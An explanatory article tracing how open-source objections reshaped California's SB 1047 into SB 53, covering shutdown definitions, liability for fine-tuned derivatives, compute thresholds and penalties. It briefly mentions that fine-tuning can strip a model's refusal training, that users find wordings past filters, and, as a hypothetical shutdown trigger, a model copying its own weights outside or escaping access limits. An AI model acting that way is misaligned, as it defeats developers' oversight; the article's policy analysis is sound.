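# How open-source objections reshaped California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

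## What the two bills were and what open weights are

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024 and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025 to guard against catastrophes involving the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener authored both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day.

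SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to put controls in place before training began, including a way to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

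Much of the dispute over SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A company with a duty to shut down a model can do so if the model runs only on its own computers, but it has no direct way to shut down copies it has given away.

### Training, weights and compute

A large language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the model, and predicts the next piece of text. The stored numbers are the weights, or parameters, and their values come from training rather than being written by hand. Training begins with more or less random weights. The computer runs the calculation on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that came next, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one by a tiny amount. It repeats this over trillions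 of fragments of text, until the weights hold whatever the model has learned. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs.

Weights are numbers, so they can be stored in an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model of that size requires expensive specialised chips, but copying the file requires only an internet connection and enough time.

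Both bills use the amount of arithmetic in training as their measure of a model's size. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Of the six operations, two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with one trillion weights and a training text of 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26, a 1 with 26 zeros after it.

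That figure, 10^26, is the main threshold in both bills. SB 1047 also had a cost test, so a model counted as a "covered model", the bill's term for a model within its scope, only if the computing power used to train it would also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill from June 2024, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold in computing power. The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. A year later, Wiener's office wrote as though some companies had already crossed the threshold. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces his statement that SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model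 with 10^26 FLOP, and that these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It uses the same procedure as the original training but starts from finished weights, which makes it cheap. The Assembly committee cited leaked figures, which it warned might not be entirely reliable, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a noticeable change takes one token of fine-tuning data for every 65 million tokens used in the original training.

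The committee's arithmetic shows that someone with access to a model's weights can change how it behaves with a tiny fraction of the original developer's budget. A change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, and the committee left open how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe. A short round of fine-tuning is generally better at changing a model's manner, such as what it refuses to do, than at teaching it a new field of science.

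### What a developer gives up when it releases the weights

Most people who use a large model reach it through a website or an app. Their questions go to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answers. Because the weights stay on those computers, the developer can log requests, filter questions and answers, close accounts, replace the model with a corrected version, or shut it off. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but this also happens on the developer's computers, so the developer can inspect the new data and refuse the job.

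The developer of an open-weight model posts the model's weights online, and people can run the model wherever they like. In the California debate, people usually called these models "open source". Programmers have traditionally used that phrase for software whose human-readable code anyone can get and use to rebuild the program. Many developers who release weights keep their training data private, so "open-weight" is the more exact term.

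Suppose a developer learns, a month after launch, that its model will help plan an attack on a city's water system if the request is phrased in a certain way. If the model is hosted, staff can search the records for anyone who tried it, close those accounts, block the phrasing and, if that fails, withdraw the model the same day. If the developer has released the weights, it can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. It cannot recall or disable copies that people have already downloaded, including those in other countries.

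The developer also can't see how people use those copies, because they run on other people's machines and send no data back. It may therefore never find out whether anyone noticed the flaw. It can publish a repaired version, but that will only help users who want the repair.

Third, the developer loses control over how the model is modified. Developers usually train a model to decline dangerous requests before releasing it, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. A licence may forbid this, but to enforce it the developer has to know who broke it, which is difficult when it can't see how the model is used.

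Developers have only partial control over the models they host, because users find wordings that get past filters and because the weights can be stolen. After a theft, a developer has no more control over the copied model than if it had released the weights. SB 1047 listed theft and "inadvertent release" of weights among the safety incidents that a developer would have to report. Some control can also remain after a developer releases the weights. Many people use open-weight models through another company that has downloaded the weights and runs the model as a service. That company, which may have no dealings with the developer, can keep records and cut off access.

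The Assembly committee also gave reasons to favor open weights, alongside the dangers. Public access to code and parameters makes a model easy to alter, including for purposes such as targeted propaganda, but it also lets independent experts examine the model's inner workings, which they cannot do with a closed model. A rule that denies this access to propagandists will generally deny it to researchers too.

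### The author, the governor and the sponsors

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat and former deputy city attorney, has sat in the State Senate since 2016, according to CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025). In November 2026 he won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first bill but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

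In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research group concerned with extinction risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group working on AI. Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, by then called Encode, also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project, an AI safety policy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed both bills. Since the bills had the same author, most of the same sponsors and some of the same opponents, a change in who was involved does not explain why the second came out so different.

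### From the first bill to the second

The dates and votes below come from the legislature's record, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) for SB 1047 and in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) for SB 53.

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes SB 1047 | 32–1 |
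| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes an amended SB 1047 | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| March 2025 | Newsom's expert group publishes a draft report | |
| 28 May 2025 | Senate passes SB 53 | 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The expert group publishes its final report | |
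| 12 September 2025 | Assembly passes an amended SB 53 | 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |

Other sources give different counts for the Assembly votes. Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9 on SB 1047, and the Senate Rules Committee's analysis of SB 53 lists 45 to 7, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. Assembly members can add their votes after the result is announced, which probably explains both differences.

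The Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, but the bill did not yet include the publishing duties, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed. Wiener added those duties in July, after the expert group's final report, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 1047 had also changed a good deal after its first Senate vote. Five of its ten amended versions came after that vote, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) describes the changes of August 2024 as substantial and as a response to advice from industry.

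The fairer comparison is between the votes on the final texts. The Senate votes were almost the same, 30 to 9 for SB 1047 and 29 to 8 for SB 53. In the Assembly, SB 53 received eleven more votes in favour and nine fewer against. Both bills passed comfortably, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken two thirds of each house. In the 80-seat Assembly that means 54 votes, six more than SB 1047 had received.

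On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The leaders of the resulting working group were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their report supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

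Newsom has since returned to the idea of a shutdown. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that convenes a new expert group. The order also raises the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

### The question

The legislature dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty for all developers and applied SB 53's new disclosure duties to open and closed developers alike. If the only problem with SB 1047 had been that developers cannot control weights they have released, the legislature could have kept the shutdown duty for hosted models and exempted open-weight ones. Why did it replace duties to control a model with duties to disclose for everyone?

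The Future of Privacy Forum's list of provisions dropped between the two bills further complicates the answer. It includes the shutdown requirement, which critics attacked as a barrier to open-source development. But it also includes the annual outside audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the penalties that rose with the cost of the computing power, which would have burdened even companies that never released model weights.

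## The full-shutdown requirement

SB 1047 required what it called a "full shutdown". For a hosted model, the engineering is fairly simple. Staff halt the training run, end the programs that answer users' requests, and lock the accounts that could restart them. The legal difficulty was the word "full", because whether a developer could publish its weights and still comply depended on whose copies of the model had to stop. The legislature rewrote that part of the definition between April and August 2024.

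### How the definition changed

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as making a covered model stop running, along with every copy and derivative of it, on any computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines that someone used remotely by agreement. The draft defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so on a literal reading a full shutdown included a student's downloaded copy of the weights.

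The phrase about custody could also be read more narrowly, with "a person" meaning whoever had the duty to shut the model down, which would leave the student out. Nearly every computer is in someone's possession, so if "a person" meant anybody, the phrase excluded almost nothing. Courts usually assume that a legislature put words into a statute for a reason, which favours the narrower reading. But a company about to spend $100 million on training would not want its plans to depend on winning that argument.

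The California Legislature's 5 June draft replaced "a person" with the "nonderivative model developer" (the company that trained the original model) or a person operating a computing cluster. It also excluded from a full shutdown any model used under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. Open licences usually fit this description because the developer posts one set of terms, and anyone who accepts them gets the model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a commentary on these amendments, linked the exclusion to worries among supporters of open models that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement.

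The June wording protected open release but had other problems. Because the definition included computers belonging to cluster operators, it could be read literally as requiring a developer to be able to stop copies on a cloud company's machines. The exclusion solved this for openly licensed copies, but not for copies that a developer had supplied under a negotiated contract. The exclusion might also have been too wide. Many people use hosted models under standard, non-negotiated terms, so a company could have argued that its own hosted service fell outside the duty.

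Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a replacement definition. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047* (2024), dropped both the custody phrase and the licence exclusion. A full shutdown would mean stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee said it wanted to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control and to let developers put the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of into the model.

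The committee's replacement did not limit the second item, "a covered model", to models the developer controlled. The same text counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a covered model derivative, which made this gap less important. The student's download was therefore a derivative that the developer did not control. A critic could still have argued that an exact copy of a covered model is itself a covered model and so falls under the second item.

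The enrolled bill, the final text that the California Legislature passed, closed this gap. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". It also replaced the committee's "any of" with "all of", so a developer could not comply by being able to stop only one of the three.

The California Legislature's comparison of the 22 August draft with the enrolled bill shows the same definition in both. The last change to it therefore came after the committee's proposal of 18 June and no later than 22 August. The legislature amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and any of these amendments could have added the missing words.

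| Text | Copies that a full shutdown included | A copy downloaded under an open licence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April draft | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included on a literal reading |
| 5 June draft | Copies on computers of the original developer or a cluster operator, except under non-negotiated licences | Excluded |
| Committee proposal, 18 June | The covered model, and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded, if a copy counts only as a derivative |
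| Enrolled bill | The covered model and derivatives, if controlled by a developer | Excluded |

### What a developer had to do

Every version of the bill required the developer to put the shutdown capability in place before training began. This timing fits the bill's concern with models that act without instructions, since a model could in principle do that during training or testing.

Early drafts let developers exempt a model from the shutdown duty. Under the California Legislature's April text, the duty lasted only until the developer made a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, accounting for later modifications. A developer could attempt this before training or after testing the finished model. By June the determination had become a "limited duty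 exemption" and the standard "reasonable assurance", but qualifying still released the developer from the shutdown duty.

The exemption was harder to use for an open-weight model because the developer had to consider what the model might do after modification. The April draft counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Still, a developer that met the standard had no shutdown duty and could release the weights regardless of whose copies the definition covered.

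The Assembly committee removed this exemption in the same package that narrowed the definition of full shutdown. It reasoned that a bill that treated models above a certain size as risky should not fully exempt some of them. Every developer of a covered model would now need a shutdown capability, even one with strong evidence that its model was harmless, but that capability would have to cover fewer copies of the model.

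The enrolled bill let each developer set the conditions for a full shutdown of its model. The developer would have to describe those conditions in detail in a written safety and security protocol, its plan for managing severe risks. It would also have to follow the protocol as written, publish a redacted version, and show the full text to the Attorney General on request.

For instance, a developer might write in its protocol that it would stop a model if the model copied its own weights to an outside computer, or if staff could no longer limit what the model could access. If the developer left the model running after either event, it would break its protocol and probably the law. The final text also required the developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a power company that relied on a hosted model to balance its grid might need time to switch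 to another system.

Early drafts of the bill, from April and June, also explicitly let a court order the full shutdown of a covered model, as well as the deletion of the model and its weights after harm or in the face of imminent danger. For violations before 2026, the June draft allowed a shutdown order only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's analysis of 18 June still listed court-ordered shutdown among the remedies.

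The bill that the legislature passed in late August no longer listed shutdown or deletion among the remedies. But it still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court considered appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a company to shut down a model on its own servers.

### The argument that the duty barred open release

Critics of the bill relied on a short argument:

1. The law requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model.
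2. Nobody can stop a copy that someone else has downloaded.
3. A developer therefore cannot lawfully release its weights.

The technical claim that nobody can stop a downloaded copy is true of the developer under every draft. A developer could release the weights with software that needs permission from a central server to run, but anyone who has the weights can load them into different software.

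Whether the claim about the law was correct depended on the date of the draft. The April draft supported it if "a person" meant anybody, but even on that reading the argument overstated the restriction, because a developer with a positive safety determination was exempt from the shutdown requirement. A developer therefore could not release the weights of a covered model until it had made that determination. This was still a serious restriction on the large models the bill covered, since critics doubted that anyone could make such a determination for a model that strangers would modify.

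From 5 June, the draft expressly excluded weights released under an ordinary open licence, so the argument no longer worked for them. The committee's version excluded them in a different way, and the enrolled bill did so most clearly. If a developer has to shut down only the copies it controls, being unable to stop other people's copies doesn't prevent it from releasing the weights.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained, in a passage the committee quoted, that even after the June exclusion developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, which would impede open release. It called the new exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". The criticism of the wording was fair, because the draft referred to open models indirectly, through a phrase about licences that are not discretionary. It already defined "open-source artificial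 intelligence model" but used that term only for an advisory committee's work. The claim that the exclusion was insufficient is hard to defend with respect to shutdown, because an open licence fits the exclusion closely. The same passage also objected to liability for other people's misuse, which the June exclusion did not limit.

### The replies

Wiener answered the shutdown objection in an open letter on 20 May, saying that the duty applied to models still in the developer's possession and not to open copies elsewhere. This was a reasonable account of what he intended, and the narrower reading of the custody phrase supports it. But the draft at the time, dated 16 May, still used the words "a person" and did not make this limit clear. The critics had found a real defect, and the amendment of 5 June is good evidence that Wiener agreed.

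In its June analysis, the Assembly committee called the shutdown duty "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and told that community that the models it downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The committee was right about downloaded copies, because its proposed text treated them as derivatives outside the developer's control. But it slightly overstated the limit when it said the bill covered only models that developers themselves control. The proposed definition applied that limit to derivatives, not to "a covered model".

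Critics kept raising the objection after these changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, did so in a statement against the bill. In early August, Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, wrote in Fortune that SB 1047 would require a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete.

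Li's description would have been a fair reading of the April draft, but it was out of date by August. The June amendments had taken downloaded copies out of the definition, either through the licence exclusion or by limiting derivatives to those under a developer's control. Her only remaining support would have been the words "a covered model", if the amendments of 20 June and 3 July had left them without a limit, and she would still have had to ignore that the bill treated an unmodified copy as a derivative.

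Her point about hesitation is harder to dismiss, because programmers act on what they believe a law says. A small company choosing a model to build on may not follow a bill through ten amended versions. But this fear goes away once people know the actual rule, so it is more a reason to draft and explain a law clearly than to abandon a duty that doesn't cover their copies.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, disputed Li's account in August, and a Brookings Institution commentary also defended the bill in September. By then the defenders had the stronger argument on shutdown, because Marcus was writing after the June changes and Brookings after the legislature had passed the final text with its two explicit control limits.

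### Four copies under the final text

Suppose a developer trains a covered model, runs it as a paid service and publishes the weights. Copies soon exist in four places.

The developer must be able to promptly shut down the copies of the model it controls, including those on its own servers and the test versions its researchers run internally. Releasing the weights does not remove this duty for the copies it keeps.

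A student who runs a covered model on a laptop has probably compressed it to make it fit. Compression changes the stored numbers without exposing the model to new data, so it isn't fine-tuning under the bill's definition, and the result is still a covered model derivative. The bill did not require the developer to be able to shut down the student's copy, because the developer does not control it. The student had no shutdown duty either, because the duty applied only to developers, meaning those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale.

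A competing company might download the weights and offer the model to its own customers from its own cloud account. The original developer has no access to that account, so under the natural reading of the shutdown requirement, it would not have to be able to shut down this copy.

The bill's wording is slightly ambiguous. Its definition of full shutdown refers to derivatives controlled by "a developer", while its cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties refer to those controlled by "the developer". If the rival has trained its own covered model, it is also a developer, so read literally, the definition would require the original developer to be able to shut down the rival's copy. A court would probably reject this reading, since it would make the original company responsible for switching off its competitor's business. The more sensible reading is that the rival must be able to shut down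 the copy as part of its own duty. If the rival has trained no covered model, it has no such duty.

Section 22604(a)(6) of the California Legislature's enrolled bill required operators of computing clusters to have written policies and procedures for their own shutdown capability when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

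The provision refers to "models" rather than "covered models" and applies regardless of who trained them. If a customer rented that much capacity and ran someone else's open-weight model on part of it, the cloud company would need to be able to cut off those machines. The cloud company's shutdown duty could therefore apply to an open-weight copy even if the developer's did not.

The bill limited this duty to very large installations. A computing cluster had to have fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes

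10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A leading AI chip of 2024 performed roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, so reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 chips. The bill did not say how quickly a customer's share of the cluster had to be able to train a covered model. In principle, 16 chips could train one in about 200 years. Any workable reading would have to assume a realistic training period, which would exclude the small groups of chips that most users of open-weight models rent.

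The duty on computing cluster operators changed less than the duty on developers. In the April and June drafts, operators had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The final text removed those words and required operators to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources, but it did not specify what should cause them to act. Operators also now had to assess whether new customers intended to train a covered model, rather than whether they intended to deploy one. The shutdown capability still extended to machines that only operated a model. An operator that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

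This provision is the closest in the final bill to the kill switch that Li described, but the switch belongs to the owner of the machines and stops only those machines. The customer keeps the weights and can take them to another provider, and the developer needs no control over either. The duty also treats open and closed models alike, so it gives developers no reason to keep their weights private.

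For a model with published weights, the developer's shutdown duty ended up much weaker than its name suggests. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer could comply by switching off its own servers, even if other people's copies kept running. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however, also covered harm done with derivatives outside the developer's control, so open-source developers still had to consider what strangers might do with a modified copy.

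## Liability for modified copies of a model

Making developers responsible for copies outside their control drew a more serious objection than the shutdown duty did, and the June amendments to the shutdown duty did not address that objection. The burden depended on how much someone could change a model before the original developer was no longer responsible for it, and on what the developer had to do until then.

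### Who answered for a fine-tuned model

The April draft of SB 1047 treated any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative of it, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Most of the bill's duties fell on the developer of the original model, however much others changed it. If a second company had downloaded the weights and spent $500 million on further training, the result would still have been a derivative of the first company's model.

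Some of the bill's supporters also thought this was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the rule could have made anyone who released weights fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of those weights. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill had no reasonable definition of what made a model a derivative rather than a new model.

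The April draft also obliged the original developer to place "reasonable requirements" on people who made derivatives, to prevent critical harm. A company that had published its weights could do this only through its licence, which someone planning an attack would ignore. The final text omitted this duty.

Under the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuners needed to know the size of the original training run to apply this rule, so the draft required the developer to give them enough information to work it out.

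The June draft was unclear about how to classify a model that had been fine-tuned too much to count as a derivative. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the draft did not specify whether a fine-tuned model's total included the original training. If it did, the fine-tuner had a covered model and the duties that came with it. If it didn't, the model could fall into neither category, and nobody would be responsible for it. The first reading is more natural, since both rounds of training produced the finished weights.

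Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who used at least that much computation to fine-tune a covered model would count as the developer of a new covered model. In August, Wiener added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million.

The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was easier to apply than a threshold of a quarter of the original model's compute, because a fine-tuner needed to know only its own compute and costs. It also transferred responsibility sooner for most covered models, since it was the lower of the two thresholds whenever the original model took more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

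### Four fine-tunes of one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $150 million training a base model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or $7.5 million per 10^25 FLOP. Four companies download the weights and fine-tune them at the same price per FLOP.

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Share of original compute | April draft | 5 June draft | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | $750 | 0.0005% | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer, but see below |
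| 10^25 FLOP | $7.5 million | 5% | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer, but see below |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $15 million | 10% | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | 20% | Original developer | Original developer | Fine-tuner |

The June threshold for this model was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or $37.5 million of fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for even the largest of the four. The enrolled bill's threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs $22.5 million at this price. Any fine-tuner who reached it would already have spent more than $10 million, so the $10 million condition doesn't affect who becomes a developer here. It would matter only if computing cost less than half as much.

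The committee slightly overstated the change when it said that responsibility "switches over" to the fine-tuner at the threshold. The enrolled bill required the original developer's safety plan to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model that could cause a critical harm. The original developer would therefore have had to consider the $30 million fine-tune before releasing its model's weights, though the fine-tuner would have had its own duties to test and safeguard the result.

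Fine-tuning can also happen in stages. If one company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another downloads the result and adds the same again, the total passes the threshold but neither company has reached it alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments made clear that neither would have any obligations. This protected the second company, which might have no way of knowing how much fine-tuning the first had done. Calvin expected ordinary legal standards to stop people from deliberately splitting a run to avoid the rule.

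The $750 fine-tune shows why the committee doubted its own rule. The committee had calculated a ratio for GPT-4 of one fine-tuning token for every 65 million training tokens. At that ratio, a noticeable change to the base model in the example would cost a little over two dollars, yet the original developer was responsible for every modification costing up to $22.5 million. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible" and proposed letting a state agency revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

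### A possible gap for cheap fine-tunes

The table's last column depends on how a court would read section 22602(f)(3) of the California Legislature's enrolled bill. It defined a covered model derivative to include a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which ... exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, the provision required a fine-tuned copy to meet both conditions. The $15 million version meets both, but the $7.5 million and $750 versions cost too little, and they don't qualify as new covered models either. On this reading, the definition leaves out the cheap fine-tunes most people would make, including those that remove a model's safeguards.

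The history of the wording suggests a drafting mistake. The committee's June version of this provision had no cost condition, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) mentioned none when it described the bill in July. The August amendments added the $10 million condition to the definition of a covered model, where it kept small fine-tuners from becoming developers. The same words also appeared in the definition of a derivative, where they oddly remove the original developer's responsibility for copies that someone altered cheaply. Calvin's account of the amendments mentions only the protection for fine-tuners.

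The literal reading also makes less sense as computing gets cheaper. Once 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs less than $10 million, no amount of fine-tuning can satisfy both conditions, so no copy counts as a derivative under this provision. The legislature probably did not intend the category to become empty.

Outside summaries disagreed on the definition of a derivative. One on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech included the cost condition, although it mistakenly described the computing limit as a minimum. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer that defends the bill, defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

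A developer would have been unwise to rely on the gap. Another part of the definition covered any copy "combined with other software", which is how models are nearly always run. The ban on release also applied if the original covered model would "materially enable" a critical harm. An attacker who spent $750 altering a model that cost $150 million to train would have depended heavily on the original, even if the altered copy fell outside the definition.

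### What the original developer owed

The bill required a developer's safety and security protocol to include a procedure for testing both the covered model and its derivatives, and to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". It defined these to include fine-tuning, giving a model new tools, and removing its safeguards. A developer releasing an open model could therefore not have met this requirement by testing only whether the finished model refused dangerous requests.

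Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives, and to make the actions of each traceable to the model or derivative responsible. The traceability duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", so it would have been less demanding for copies the developer could not see.

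Finally, the developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban and the duties on testing and safeguards covered copies on other people's computers, but the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting did not.

The ban extended beyond open release. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the July text restricted commercial and public use without mentioning private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether the ban covered them. The final text also prohibited a developer from using such a model internally except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

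### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

By June the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance", both to qualify for an exemption and in the safety protocol. Under the bill, this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

To give reasonable assurance, a developer has to be able to say, with some confidence, that its model won't pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care is instead a standard of conduct, which a developer meets by doing what a reasonable person would do in the same position. A company might hire good outside testers, give them months to modify its model, and fix what they find, yet still be unable to say what a clever stranger could do with the model next year. That company would have a strong case that it took reasonable care, but it is much less clear whether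 it could give reasonable assurance.

The change therefore helped open-weight developers most, because they know the least about what will happen to their models. Calvin gave a similar reason for the change, saying that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

The final text listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
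- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

The bill called these "relevant but not conclusive". Dean Ball, a critic of the bill from the beginning, had hoped for a rule under which the safety plan would largely settle whether a developer was liable. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he feared that the result would essentially be strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, especially for those who release open models.

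The text does not support strict liability, since nearly every duty about derivatives depends on reasonable care or unreasonable risk. But Ball had a point that after a catastrophe, a jury may find it hard to believe that the precautions were adequate, so even a developer with an excellent protocol could not be certain of winning. The ban on release also depended on whether there was an unreasonable risk, not on whether the developer had been careful. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not specify this.

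### Harms that did not count

"Critical harm" was a narrow term. A fraud ring that used a modified model to steal $1 million would have fallen far short of it. The final text also excluded harms in three situations, all of which affected a developer's responsibility for copies it did not control.

Harm didn't count if it resulted from information that a model provided but an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. The August amendments added the words "by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that if a model pulled together obscure virology papers as only an expert could, the exclusion would not apply merely because the papers were public.

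The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause that harm. For example, the developer of an open-weight model would not have been responsible for an attack on a power grid if the criminals wrote the attack program themselves and used the model only to translate their ransom note.

The last exclusion was for harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Calvin gave the example of someone who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions.

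The bill never defined "materially enable", and the but-for test can be hard to apply when an attacker has several models to choose from. If an attacker used one company's open-weight model but could have used a rival's equally capable one, the harm would probably have happened without the first model. Both companies could make this argument, and a court might be reluctant to excuse them both.

### Who could sue, and for how much

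Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's safety duties. For a first violation, the final text allowed civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model. The limit rose to 30 percent for a later violation. For the base model in the example, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. In the April version, the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

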